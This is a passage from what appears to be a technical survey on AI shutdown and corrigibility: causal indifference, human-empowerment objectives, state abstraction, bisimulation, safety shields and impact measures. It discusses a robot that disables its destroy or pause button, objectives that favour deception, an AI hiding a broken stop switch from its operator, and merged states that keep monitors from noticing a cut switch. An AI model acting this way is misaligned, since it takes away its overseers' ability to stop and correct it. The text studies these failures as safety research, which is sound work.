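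AG EF off also involves more than one path, but we can check it from the edges alone. To check causation, we must compare two runs with the same human in the same mood, where only the AI's behaviour differs. Computer scientists call a property that compares runs a hyperproperty. Carey and Everitt make these comparisons with structural causal models, in which each event depends on its causes and on a chance factor, such as the human's mood. We can hold that factor fixed while changing what the AI does.

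One way to remove the AI's incentive to cause or prevent a request is causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt analyse along with other methods. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb E[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb E[R^S\mid do(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ rewards it for the task, $R^S$ rewards it for shutting down, and "do" means that we set the human's decision ourselves. The agent gains nothing by influencing a decision that the formula holds fixed. It still has a reason to keep the switch working and to avoid building disobedient subagents, because half of its score comes from the case where the human orders a shutdown. But it has no reason to keep the human well informed, and it may still influence the request by accident.

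### Agents that maximise human power

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making human control the AI's goal instead of a limit on how it pursues other goals. The AI's overriding objective would be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it.

The formula for such a goal is easy to get wrong. Harms had earlier defined power as a difference between two averages. We pick two sets of possible values at random and let the second stand in for what the human really wants. Both averages measure how good the outcome is by the first set of values. We take the average when the human acts on the first set and subtract the average when the human acts on the second. Harms later withdrew this definition because an AI can raise the score by lowering the second average.

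For example, suppose people are equally likely to want a red house or a blue one. The right colour is worth 1, the wrong colour 0 and a burnt-down house −10. An AI that paints the house as requested scores $1-0.5=0.5$. Another AI burns the house down whenever the request matches what the person really wants, and otherwise paints it as requested. The request matches half the time in the first average and always in the second, so this AI scores $-4.5-(-10)=5.5$. It scores higher than the first AI even though it would burn down nearly every house, since people usually ask for what they want.

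Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid subtracting anything. The version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from 2026, defines a person's power in state $s$ as

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. It takes into account that people make mistakes. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, and the suggested value is 2, so reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

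The AI combines everyone's power in a way that protects the people with the least power. At the usual setting, no gain for one other person can make up for reducing someone's options from two to one.

In a gridworld test, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on this kind of objective without telling it the human's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way so that the human could pass. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small environment with one human.

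The 2026 paper also derives how often an AI should ask for confirmation. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the human's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89%. That rises to 96.4% if the AI asks for one confirmation and falls to 95.8% if it asks for two. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys. Correcting such an AI is fairly easy, as long as the correction doesn't reduce human power as the AI measures it.

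Permanent shutdown often reduces human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* analyses a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because a working button gives the human at most about one more bit of choice, and pressing it means losing the robot's help forever. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if it estimates that the human would lose too much power during a pause. An AI that overestimates its own usefulness would therefore be especially hard to stop. The paper doesn't regard this behaviour as clearly undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as measured. But it violates the requirement by Soares and colleagues that an agent not prevent shutdown, and it also violates AG EF off if the destroy button is the only way to turn the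 robot off for good.

The same objective can favour deception, because the robot may have a reason to create false beliefs if people would cooperate better with false beliefs about each other. The paper suggests penalising the robot for the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. It also calls for independent attempts to find failures, partly because an AI with an inaccurate model of people could wrongly conclude that it was empowering them.

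It also matters whose power is counted. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested assistants that helped one user while a bystander was present, in 400 random gridworld layouts. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred and pursued the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96% of layouts, with the highest rate among those that could freeze the bystander in place.

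The paper measures this loss by comparing the assistant with one that acts at random, so it too compares runs. According to the paper, measures based on reachable states can miss the loss. For example, a bystander may still end up in many different places, but only because other agents put them there. In a preliminary test, giving the user and the bystander equal weight increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where it had fallen, but the user achieved less.

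Measuring power exactly requires a model of the world and the people in it, which is impractical for most real systems. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses an approximation for coding assistants, training them to write only predictable text, which leaves the important design decisions to the human. Another language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the training example ends before the cumulative probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and successive words of probability 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the assistant would learn to write the first three words, whose combined probability is 0.77, and leave the fourth to the human. This method gives people more control over their code, but it doesn't address whether they can still correct an assistant that acts by itself.

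## Which safety properties survive when states are merged

So far we have taken the graph as given. But any graph of a real system leaves out some facts, so each state stands for many different situations. Leaving out one more fact can change whether shutdown seems to stay possible.

A state equivalence is a rule for treating several states as one. Merging the equivalent states produces a smaller graph, the quotient graph, in which each node is a group of original states. There are two ways to decide whether one group has an edge to another:

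- A may edge leads from group $C$ to group $D$ if some state in $C$ has an edge to some state in $D$.
- A must edge leads from $C$ to $D$ if every state in $C$ has an edge to some state in $D$.

Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, used versions of both, which they called "free" and "constrained" transitions. A graph built from recorded browsing sessions has may edges, because one click in one session adds an edge for every state that counts as the same page. If an empty shopping basket and a full one count as the same page, a click from the full basket to the payment page also gives the empty basket an edge to the payment page.

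### Forgetting the switch

Suppose an engineer leaves the condition of the switch out of the switch-and-record example. The six reachable states become four.

| Merged state | Original states | May edges to | Must edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, record kept | 111, 101 | itself; on, record erased; off, record kept | itself; on, record erased |
| On, record erased | 110, 100 | itself; off, record erased | itself |
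| Off, record kept | 011 | itself | itself |
| Off, record erased | 010 | itself | itself |

With may edges, an off state is reachable from every state, so AG EF off holds. Cutting the switch now leads from a merged state back to itself, as waiting does. Apart from the names of the actions, this is the graph we would get if the AI could not cut the switch, so cutting it is wrongly classed as safe.

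With must edges, no on state has an edge to an off state, because a press works in 111 but not in 101. Shutdown therefore looks impossible even from the start, where one press is actually enough. The same merger gives false reassurance with may edges and a false alarm with must edges.

The false alarm can persist even if the operator takes away the AI's ability to cut the switch. Nothing leads to 101 any more, but if the engineer forms the groups from the list of facts, 101 is still in the same group as 111 and still prevents the must edge. Removing unreachable states first would solve this, but it may require building the full graph, which engineers often merge states to avoid. For example, in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long construct a merged model of a program without examining the unmerged one.

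### Every path and some path

Both errors follow from a general result about simulation that Grumberg sets out in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*. One graph simulates another if it can match every step in the other. Matched states must have the same labels, and whenever the simulated graph has an edge from one state to another, the state matching the first must have an edge to a state matching the second. If we merge only states with the same labels, the may graph simulates the original.

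If every path in the may graph has some property, every path in the original graph has it too. This is because each original edge produces a may edge, so replacing each state in an original path with its group gives a path in the may graph with the same labels.

Claims that some path exists don't carry over to the real system, because a path in the may graph can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. In the merged example, the AI can cut the switch and the human can then turn the AI off. In the real system, this sequence is impossible because the cut leads to 101, but the successful press starts from 111.

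Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate the problem with a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If it starts at 0, it is at an odd number after three steps, so it can't be back at 0. But merging all the positive numbers into one state creates a three-step path from 0 to "positive", to "positive" again and back to 0.

Conversely, every path in the must graph corresponds to a real path. If a must path goes through the groups $C_0, C_1, C_2, \dots$, then any state in $C_0$ has an edge to some state in $C_1$, which has an edge to some state in $C_2$, and so on along the path. However, the must graph may leave out other real paths.

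| Result on the merged graph | With may edges | With must edges |
|---|---|---|
| Every path has the property | true of the original | no conclusion |
| Some path lacks the property | no conclusion | true of the original |
| Some path has the property | no conclusion | true of the original |
| No path has the property | true of the original | no conclusion |

AG EF off and AG EF start each combine a claim about all paths with a claim that some path exists, so neither kind of edge is enough by itself.

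Simulation in both directions isn't enough either. The switch-and-record example and a version without the "cut" edges show why, if states are labeled only by whether the AI is on and whether the record exists. The full graph contains the smaller one, so it can match every step the smaller one takes. The smaller graph can also match every step of the full one. It matches a cut by staying in the same state, and after a cut the AI can only wait or erase the record, which it can also do with the switch intact. Any claim that is only about all paths, or only about some path, is therefore either true in both graphs or false in both. But AG EF off, which combines the two kinds of claim, is false in the full graph and true in the smaller one.

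### When the merged graph gives no answer

Dams and colleagues solve this by using both may and must edges in one merged graph. In a formula, "for every path" ranges over may edges, and "for some path" ranges over must edges. They prove that any formula that holds in the merged graph under this reading also holds in the original graph.

In the merged example, AG EF off doesn't hold under this reading, because no path of must edges leads from an on state to an off state. Its negation, that the AI can reach a state from which it will stay on whatever happens, doesn't hold either, because each on state has a may edge to an off state. We can prove neither, which is the right result for a graph that leaves out the switch. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) uses a similar reading with an explicit third truth value for such cases.

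The merged graph is still enough to answer questions about the record. The must edges prove that the AI can reach a state where the record is erased from the start state, and the may edges prove that it can't be restored after that. An engineer who only needed to protect the data could safely leave the switch out of the model.

When the answer is unknown, we usually split a group and try again. We look for a path that enters a group at one state and leaves it from another, and put those two states in separate groups. For example, the path "cut, then press" separates 111 from 101, so the merged graph again shows the condition of the switch.

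If we use only may edges, adding detail to the states can make a property fail and then hold again. Suppose the AI needs a key to cut the switch and has no way to get one. If the states record only whether the AI is on, AG EF off holds in the may graph. If we add the condition of the switch, the property fails, because each group includes states in which the AI has the key, so the graph has a "cut" edge. If we also add the key, the property holds again. Piribauer and Zschuppe's results imply that for some systems with infinitely many states, this can go on forever. However finely we divide such a system into finitely many groups, one finer division makes a certain property true and another makes it false.

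### Bisimulation depends on the labels

Merging states is safe for both kinds of claim if the states are bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every step from either one, the other has a step to a state bisimilar to the one reached. All the states in a group then have edges to the same groups, so the may edges and the must edges are the same.

Grumberg's notes give the theorem that bisimilar graphs agree on every formula in the notation of E and A. The proof starts with the labels, which are the same in any two bisimilar states, so the states agree on whether the AI is off. They also agree on EF off, because any path from one of them to an off state has a matching path from the other. Since this is true of every pair of bisimilar states, matching the paths again shows that they agree on AG EF off.

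Simulation in both directions is weaker than bisimulation because it allows a different matching for each direction. In the comparison above, the smaller graph matched 101 with 111. Bisimulation doesn't allow that pair, because 111 has an edge to an off state that 101 can't match.

To find the largest groups of bisimilar states, we can start with one group for each combination of labels. We then split any group whose members differ in which groups their edges lead to, and repeat until nothing splits. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm of this kind that accepts any starting division. The result depends on the starting division, as the reachable states of the switch-and-record example show. Action names matter only in the second row.

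| What we label | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing | all six states together |
| Only the names of the actions | 111; 110; 101; and 100, 011, 010 together |
| Whether the record exists | 111; 101; 011; and 110, 100, 010 together |
| Whether the AI is on | 111, 110 together; 101, 100 together; 011, 010 together |
| Both facts | six separate states |

Without labels, the whole graph shrinks to a single state with an edge to itself, because every state has an outgoing edge and all steps look the same. Naming the actions separates some states, but the state where nobody can stop the AI (100) is still merged with one where the AI is off.

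If we label only the record, all states without the record merge, whether the switch is intact, cut or pressed. While the record exists, the switch matters even though it isn't labelled, because turning the AI off protects the record. Once the AI has erased the record, we can no longer distinguish an AI that has been turned off from one whose switch has been cut.

If we label only whether the AI is on, we get three groups of states, which we can call stoppable, unstoppable and off. AG EF off has the same truth value in this smaller graph as in the original. Cutting the switch leads from "stoppable" to "unstoppable", while erasing the record leaves the AI in the same group. We can therefore ignore the record when checking shutdown, but not the switch. The engineer doesn't have to label the switch, because the splitting procedure finds it from the label "off".

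This precision means that bisimulation can shrink a graph only so far, as Dams and colleagues point out. They add that a graph with both may and must edges can be as small as we like, but that shrinking it leaves more questions unanswered.

### What the human can force after merging

Merging bisimilar states may not preserve forced reachability, because bisimulation ignores who moves at each node. Suppose two nodes each have one edge to an off state and one to an unstoppable state, but the human moves at one node and the AI at the other. If we label only on and off, these nodes are bisimilar and satisfy the same E and A claims. But the human can force a shutdown only from the node where the human moves. In a turn-based game, labelling each node with the player who moves there solves this.

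Forgetting the switch also makes it hard to tell whether the human can force a shutdown. In the turn-based version of the merged example, a press now has two possible results. If the human can pick any may edge, they always pick the one to the off state. Every AI move, including a cut, leads to a node where they can do this, so the human seems able to force a shutdown from everywhere, even after a cut. If the opponent decides what a press does, the human seems unable to force a shutdown from any on state, even when the switch is intact. This second approach gives false alarms, but it never makes a cut look safe.

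Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, give an exact test for games, including those in which the players move at once. Two imaginary players, a challenger and a defender, compare the merged graph with the real one. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger chooses a move for the human in the merged graph.
2. The defender chooses a move for the human in the real graph.
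3. The challenger chooses a result in the real graph that is possible after the human's move there.
4. The defender chooses a result in the merged graph that is possible after the human's move there and has the same labels.

If the defender can continue forever, the real graph is an alternating simulation of the merged one for the human. Alur and colleagues prove that such a simulation exists exactly when every claim about what the human can force in the merged graph is also true of the real graph.

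The proof that such claims carry over uses the defender's replies to convert the human's winning strategy in the merged graph into one for the real graph. On each turn, the human looks up the strategy's next move in the merged graph and makes the defender's matching move in the real graph. After the AI moves, the human uses the defender's reply to that move to update their place in the merged graph. The real game always has the same labels as a merged game that the human is winning, so it also ends in shutdown.

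The test detects the error above. When the real game is at 101 and the human is to move, the challenger chooses the merged edge from "on" to "off". The defender loses because no move at 101 turns the AI off.

To preserve AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, the merged graph must also include a match for every real edge, as a may graph does, because AG covers every path.

Checking each player separately can miss what the players can do together. Suppose that in the merged graph, shutdown requires the human to press a button and the AI to confirm at the same moment, while in the real graph nothing turns the AI off. Neither player can force a shutdown alone in the merged graph, so the real graph passes the test for each player separately. The real graph fails when the human and the AI are tested as a team, because the challenger can have them press and confirm together, and the defender has no matching move.

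These definitions are easy to get wrong when players can't see the whole state, as when an operator can't see whether the switch is intact. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) corrects an earlier definition by the same authors, which was too weak to preserve what players could force. The correction adds a condition on how the matching treats states that the players can't tell apart.

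*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) shows how to represent may and must edges in games as edges with three values. A must edge counts as true, a missing edge as false, and a may edge that isn't a must edge as unknown. The press in the merged example would get the value "unknown", so this approach suits engineers who can accept that as an answer.

### Merging states by reward

Reinforcement learning has its own version of bisimulation, in which rewards take the place of labels. In the standard definition, restated in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states $s$ and $s'$ may merge only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

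$$r(s,a)=r(s',a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a),$$

where $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to any state in $C$. So each action must earn the same immediate reward in both states and be equally likely to lead to each group. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an optimal policy for the merged process is then also optimal in the original.

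This guarantee concerns only reward. Suppose the AI earns 1 per step while it is on and the record exists, nobody presses the switch during training, and trying to cut a switch that is already cut does nothing. States 111 and 101 then offer the same rewards and lead to the same groups, so they merge, and the merged process no longer distinguishes an intact switch from a cut one. Cutting the switch and waiting are equally good in the merged process, and a policy that cuts it is also optimal in the original, as the theorem guarantees.

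Other abstractions merge even more. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five types from earlier work.

| Merged states must agree on | Is the best merged policy always best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | yes |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes |
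| The best action and its value | yes |
| The best action only | no |

They applied the last three types to a small gridworld. Besides the agent's position, each state has a colour and a counter, which the agent can change. Advancing the counter always gives a reward of -1, whatever the counter shows, so all three abstractions drop it. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour. An abstraction that keeps the value of every action therefore has to keep the colour, while one that keeps only the best action and its value drops it. If nobody ever presses a stop switch, whether it works is as irrelevant to reward as what the counter shows.

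Walsh and colleagues designed an algorithm to reuse abstractions across tasks. It solves a sample of tasks, then learns each new task using only the facts that mattered in at least one of the sampled tasks. They prove that this preserves optimal policies if the sample is large enough, but acknowledge that it may fail if the sample is small or the new task is rare. If no human pressed the shutdown switch in any of the sampled tasks, the algorithm would leave the switch out of the agent's model, and it would still be missing when the agent received its first real shutdown request.

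Including presses in training makes the model represent the switch again. If being off reduces the AI's reward, a cut switch leads to more reward than an intact one, so the two states no longer merge. But the model then represents the switch as something that affects the AI's reward, and this effect also gives the AI a reason to cut it.

Making the AI indifferent to shutdown can again remove the switch from the merged model. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as the record exists, whether or not it is on. In 111, 101 and 011, its best action is to leave the record alone, and the total reward is the same. An abstraction that keeps only the best action and its value can merge all three states, so it leaves out shutdown as well as the switch. An agent with this model couldn't plan to cut the switch in order to stay on, but it might cut the switch by accident, and a monitor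 that received only the merged states wouldn't detect it.

### Nearly equivalent states

Exact equivalence is rare in practice, so researchers also measure how far apart two states are. The usual bisimulation metric satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big),$$

where $W_d$ is the average distance between the next states when we pair them up as closely as possible. Bisimilar states are at distance 0, and the best total rewards from two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extended the metric to states in different decision processes, and derived tighter bounds for merging states and for reusing policies.

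A rarely used switch makes almost no difference to this distance. Suppose the AI earns 1 per step while it is on, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the human presses with probability 0.001 at each step. An AI that is off and one that nobody can stop are $1/(1-0.9)=10$ apart. Let $x$ be the distance between having an intact switch and a cut one. If the AI waits, it earns the same in both states. With probability 0.001 the press then leads to states that are 10 apart, and otherwise the distance is still $x$. So

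$$x=0.9\,(0.999x+0.001\times10),$$

which gives $x\approx0.09$. If the AI cuts the switch instead, the two states become the same, so waiting sets the distance. A designer who merges states less than 0.1 apart would merge these two, and the loss of reward would be tiny. But the AI's operator would lose the distinction between an AI that they can stop and one that they can't.

### Safety filters over learned states

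In reinforcement learning, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, like Baheri and Wei's, is often called a shield. Some recent shields have mathematical guarantees even though they work on merged states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield on a learned model of the transitions between merged states. The model is "robust" in that it allows a range of probabilities for each transition instead of a single estimate. The paper proves that the shield is safe on the real system and always leaves the agent at least one permitted action.

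Its proof turns the learned model over groups back into a model over real states. It divides the learned probability of entering each group among the states in that group, in the same proportions as the real system does. An earlier theorem about shields then applies to the resulting model.

Such a guarantee depends on whether the learned ranges contain the true probabilities, and a forgotten switch makes this hard to establish. A press works with probability 1 in state 111 and probability 0 in state 101. If the model merges these states, only the range from 0 to 1 covers both, and a shield that has to assume the worst must assume that any press there will fail. This is the same false alarm as in the must graph. But if the training data contain 1,000 presses and all of them worked, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that presses fail at most 0.3% of the time. That calculation assumes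 that the presses are independent trials, which they aren't, because after one cut every later press fails.

Other recent methods avoid the problem by assuming that the designer knows more. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the transition probabilities, but assumes that the designer knows all the states and which transitions are possible. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the designer to know the dynamics relevant to safety, and adds safety information to each state. This makes the graph larger, but the method guarantees safety throughout training and afterwards.

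Earlier methods reviewed in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learn the states too. One uses an auto-encoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. A switch that takes up a few pixels of a camera image has little effect on the reconstruction error, so the network may leave it out of the compressed version. Training the network to predict whether a press would turn the AI off should help it keep the switch, provided the training data include cases where the press fails.

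## Which differences between states should count

Merging bisimilar states is safe because the procedure starts from a label such as "off". Reversibility and option counts don't start from a label. They depend on whether the agent can return to the same state, so someone has to decide which situations count as the same.

### From a tree to a single state

In at least one formal model of a corrigible agent, each world state includes a complete record of the world states before it. This lets the agent's reward depend on whether someone pressed a button just now or earlier. But when states contain their full history, no path leads back to an earlier state, because a history can only get longer. The graph is then a tree, and no action is reversible, including waiting.

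If all situations count as one state, every action leads from that state back to itself, so every action is reversible, including cutting the switch.

The table shows which actions are reversible from the start of the switch-and-record example under these two rules and four others.

| Situations are the same state if they agree on | Wait | Erase the record | Cut the switch | Press the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
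| Everything that has happened so far | no | no | no | no |
| All three facts | yes | no | no | no |
| Whether the record exists | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Whether the AI is on | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the switch is intact | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If only the switch counts, a ban on irreversible actions forbids cutting it and permits everything else, just as AG EF off does. This result depends on our choice to ignore all other differences between states. The actions and their effects are the same in every row, so only the choice of equivalence changes which actions count as reversible.

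AG EF off is less sensitive to this choice. When we unroll a graph into a tree, each history has the same labels and possible next steps as the situation it ends in. The tree and the graph are therefore bisimilar, so AG EF off has the same truth value in both. Adding detail can change whether a property holds if it refers to particular nodes, such as "the starting state", but not if it refers only to labels. Removing detail can affect both kinds of property, since a graph with one state can't distinguish on from off.

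A label still merges situations, though. Someone has to decide whether "off" includes a suspended program, or a machine that will restart at midnight.

Reinforcement learning researchers need to make a similar choice before an agent can learn anything. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, describes this choice as a map from histories to states, which sends histories that aren't worth distinguishing to the same state. A map that keeps all histories apart loses no information, but the agent can't learn from repetition because "no history ever repeats" (Hutter, 2014, *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*). How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. Tiny details of a camera image don't matter for driving a car, but they may help someone buying a painting tell an original from a copy.

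The 2009 paper scores each map by how briefly one can encode the resulting sequence of states and rewards, which favours states that predict what comes next. The 2014 paper shows that an agent's states need not predict the next state, as long as the histories merged into one state give each action nearly the same value. Like other reward-based ways of merging states, both methods can leave the stop switch out of the state.

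### The vase and the lamp

Relative reachability, the penalty for making states unreachable, can depend heavily on how the world is divided into states. Suppose a room contains a vase and a lamp, and a robot could break either one. As with two vases, there are four states, and the penalty for breaking either object is 1/2 without discounting.

Now suppose the lamp has a dial with ten positions, and we count each position as a different state. An intact lamp can be in ten states and a broken one in only one, which makes 11 for the lamp and 22 for the room. Breaking the lamp puts 20 of these out of reach, so the penalty is 20/22, or about 0.91. Breaking the vase puts 11 out of reach, so its penalty is still 1/2. In general, a dial with $n$ positions raises the penalty for breaking the lamp to $n/(n+1)$.

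Whether the dial counts can change what the robot does. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and a shortcut through the lamp is worth 0.7 units of reward, the robot breaks the lamp when the dial doesn't count and walks round the lamp when the dial does.

Extra detail increases the fraction of states lost by breaking the lamp only if that detail disappears with the lamp. If the dial still turns after the lamp breaks, the broken lamp also has ten states. The room then has 40 states, and breaking the lamp removes 20 of them, so the fraction lost is 1/2 again.

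If each state includes its full history, the penalty stops being informative. After any action except waiting, the actual history and the stepwise inaction baseline are on separate branches of the tree, and the robot can't reach any state on the baseline's branch. If all branches are the same size, smashing the vase gets the same penalty as stepping left. If there is only one state, the penalty is always zero.

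Krakovna and colleagues offer a version of reachability for large environments, where an agent may never reach a given state exactly but can get close. It uses a distance $\delta$ between states:

$$R_{1,\delta}(x;s)=\max_\pi\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb E\big[e^{-\delta(x_t^\pi,\,s)}\big],$$

where $x_t^\pi$ is the state after following policy $\pi$ for $t$ steps from $x$. The result is 1 if the agent can settle in $s$ and close to 0 if it can't get anywhere near. If two dial positions are 0.1 apart, an agent that can reach only one of them gets $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$ for the other, instead of 0.

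This solves the problem of near misses but still counts the lamp ten times. If a broken object is at distance 3 from an intact one, the penalty is about 0.86 for breaking the lamp and about 0.48 for breaking the vase, almost the same ratio as before. We could make the penalties equal by giving each state with an intact lamp a tenth of the usual weight, but that requires having already decided that the dial positions aren't worth distinguishing.

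*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) takes the opposite approach and proposes describing the world by billions of variables. An AI could then hardly have a large impact without disturbing most of them, and each added variable is another constraint on any attempt to do so. The method compares the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it isn't, so it fails for variables too closely tied to that difference, such as whether the AI is on. A designer might therefore have to leave out that variable, even though it matters most for shutdown.

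### Does the agent determine its own states?

Turner denies that the division into states is arbitrary. *MDPs are not subjective* answers two objections to the theorems about power-seeking. The first involves a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the graph unrolls into a tree, and every state gives the student equal power. The second objection is that what looks like one final state could "really" be a million, in which case most reward functions would favour going there.

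Turner replies that the agent's design and the task together determine the states. In Pac-Man, a trained agent receives a screen and returns a move. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the move, the screens are the states. Anyone who says that one "game over" screen stands for a huge number of states is making a claim about how the agent encodes its input, and we can check that this claim is false.

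This works for Pac-Man, but it shows which states a particular agent distinguishes, not which ones a safety rule should distinguish. It is also awkward for language-model agents, because their input is a transcript that grows with every step, so their graph is the tree until something shortens the transcript. An engineer, not the agent, supplies the yes/no facts that Baheri and Wei put in its place.

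### Turner's case against world states

Turner has also argued that measures of impact shouldn't be about world states at all. The argument in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* runs roughly as follows:

1. When people ask about impact, they want to know how big a deal something is, not how much the world has changed. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would be a huge change, but it wouldn't matter to us.
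2. Our sense of impact doesn't depend on how we describe the world. Someone who forgot what everything is made of would feel the same about a $20,000 bonus.
3. It doesn't come from a fixed measure of the physical world either. People who conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles become very unsure what matters, though the particles haven't changed. Turner went through a crisis like this, and the sense of impact returned to normal once it ended.
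4. Agents with other values would find other events important. Imaginary "Pebblehoarders" care about pebbles as much as we care about suffering.
5. If we ask why it's important to preserve an object, or access to a state, the answer is always what it means to someone.

Turner concludes that an event's impact on an agent is the change in the agent's attainable utility, which is how well the agent can get what it wants.

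The example of the stars is a good objection to any penalty that gives all states equal weight. The second and third premises are weaker, since they rely on introspection, some of it Turner's own. A defender of state-based measures could accept all five premises and still reply that a penalty doesn't have to match our feelings about impact if it makes agents behave well. One commenter asked why Turner hadn't started from cases of bad behaviour. Turner answered that people's intuitions about impact are clear enough to work from, and arguing from cases tends to mix up different safety problems. Turner also said that the theory is descriptive, so it explains why people find things impactful but not what to build.

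In the post, Turner allows any description of the world that isn't ridiculous, "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". Turner's example of a ridiculous description is that "everything is a single state".

### From states to goals

That condition moves the choice of equivalence to the choice of goals. The dissertation by Turner describes each state $s$ by its attainable utilities $V_r(s)$, one for each reward function $r$ in a chosen set $\mathcal R$. If

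$$V_r(s)=V_r(s')\quad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal R,$$

a penalty based on these numbers can't distinguish $s$ from $s'$. Choosing $\mathcal R$ therefore chooses an equivalence.

In the room with the vase and the lamp, suppose there are two goals, an intact vase and an intact lamp, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. The penalty for breaking either object is then 1/2, however many positions the dial has. But if the goals are an intact vase and each of the ten dial positions, the penalty is 10/11 for breaking the lamp and only 1/11 for breaking the vase, a worse imbalance than when we counted states. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, under certain conditions, relative reachability is the special case of this approach with one goal per state. In that case, dividing the states more finely adds goals.

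The choice of goals also determines whether the penalty covers the stop switch. If every goal in the switch-and-record example concerns the record, cutting the switch incurs no penalty, because the AI can keep or erase the record just as well afterwards. If we count both actors' moves and add the goal that the AI be off, cutting the switch is penalized. Using random goals avoids a hand-picked list, but each goal still has to assign rewards to states under some description. If that description merges states 111 and 101, no random goal can distinguish them.

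Goals still have advantages over states. Distant stars are ignored without anyone having to list them, and an operator would probably find it easier to name a few things worth being able to do than to give a complete set of distinctions between states. Mistakes may also be less dangerous. A commenter suggested, and Turner agreed, that optimising a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic, but using slightly wrong goals to measure impact need not be.

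Other comments object that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to work out its impact on people, which state-based measures don't require. They also say that people's goals are about things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that preserves what the person expects to achieve can succeed by deceiving that person, and it's unclear what preserving the real happiness of ghosts would mean. Turner added the case of an AI that distracts a driver who is about to notice a cliff, because noticing would lower the driver's estimate of what they can attain. An AI could similarly hide a broken stop switch so that its operator still feels in control.

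A further comment describes how people might merge states that allow the same things into groups, such as "within reach" and "out of reach". If a pile of money is fifty steps away, its direction hardly matters, because we can walk over and take it. If it's on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference, because we can't get it in either case.

Such groups can become outdated. The commenter's example is land ownership, which once extended upwards without limit because nobody could fly over a field. When aircraft arrived, the height at which something happened began to matter, and the law had to change. An AI that writes itself a new program could make an operator's model outdated in the same way. If the program can disable the switch remotely, two states that used to allow the same things may no longer do so.

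*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method requires an optimal value function for each auxiliary goal and gives no principled way to set the weight of the penalty. The paper's own method works with any scoring function and adjusts the weight during operation. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

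### What counts as undone in software

This choice is pressing for software agents because they act on files, databases and other people. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates what is in an agent's context, which a program can always cut back, from what the agent has changed in the world. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. An agent can compensate for an action if some further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the user's latest instructions, so whether two states are equivalent depends on what the user wants.

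The paper is about users who change their minds while the agent is working, which is a form of correction. Its method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. Over 1,008 runs, this did about as well as starting over, with about a fifteenth as many wasted steps. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility, whatever planner it uses. They measure reversibility by the share of available tools that are reversible, but an agent with one irreversible tool out of ten might use it at every step or never.

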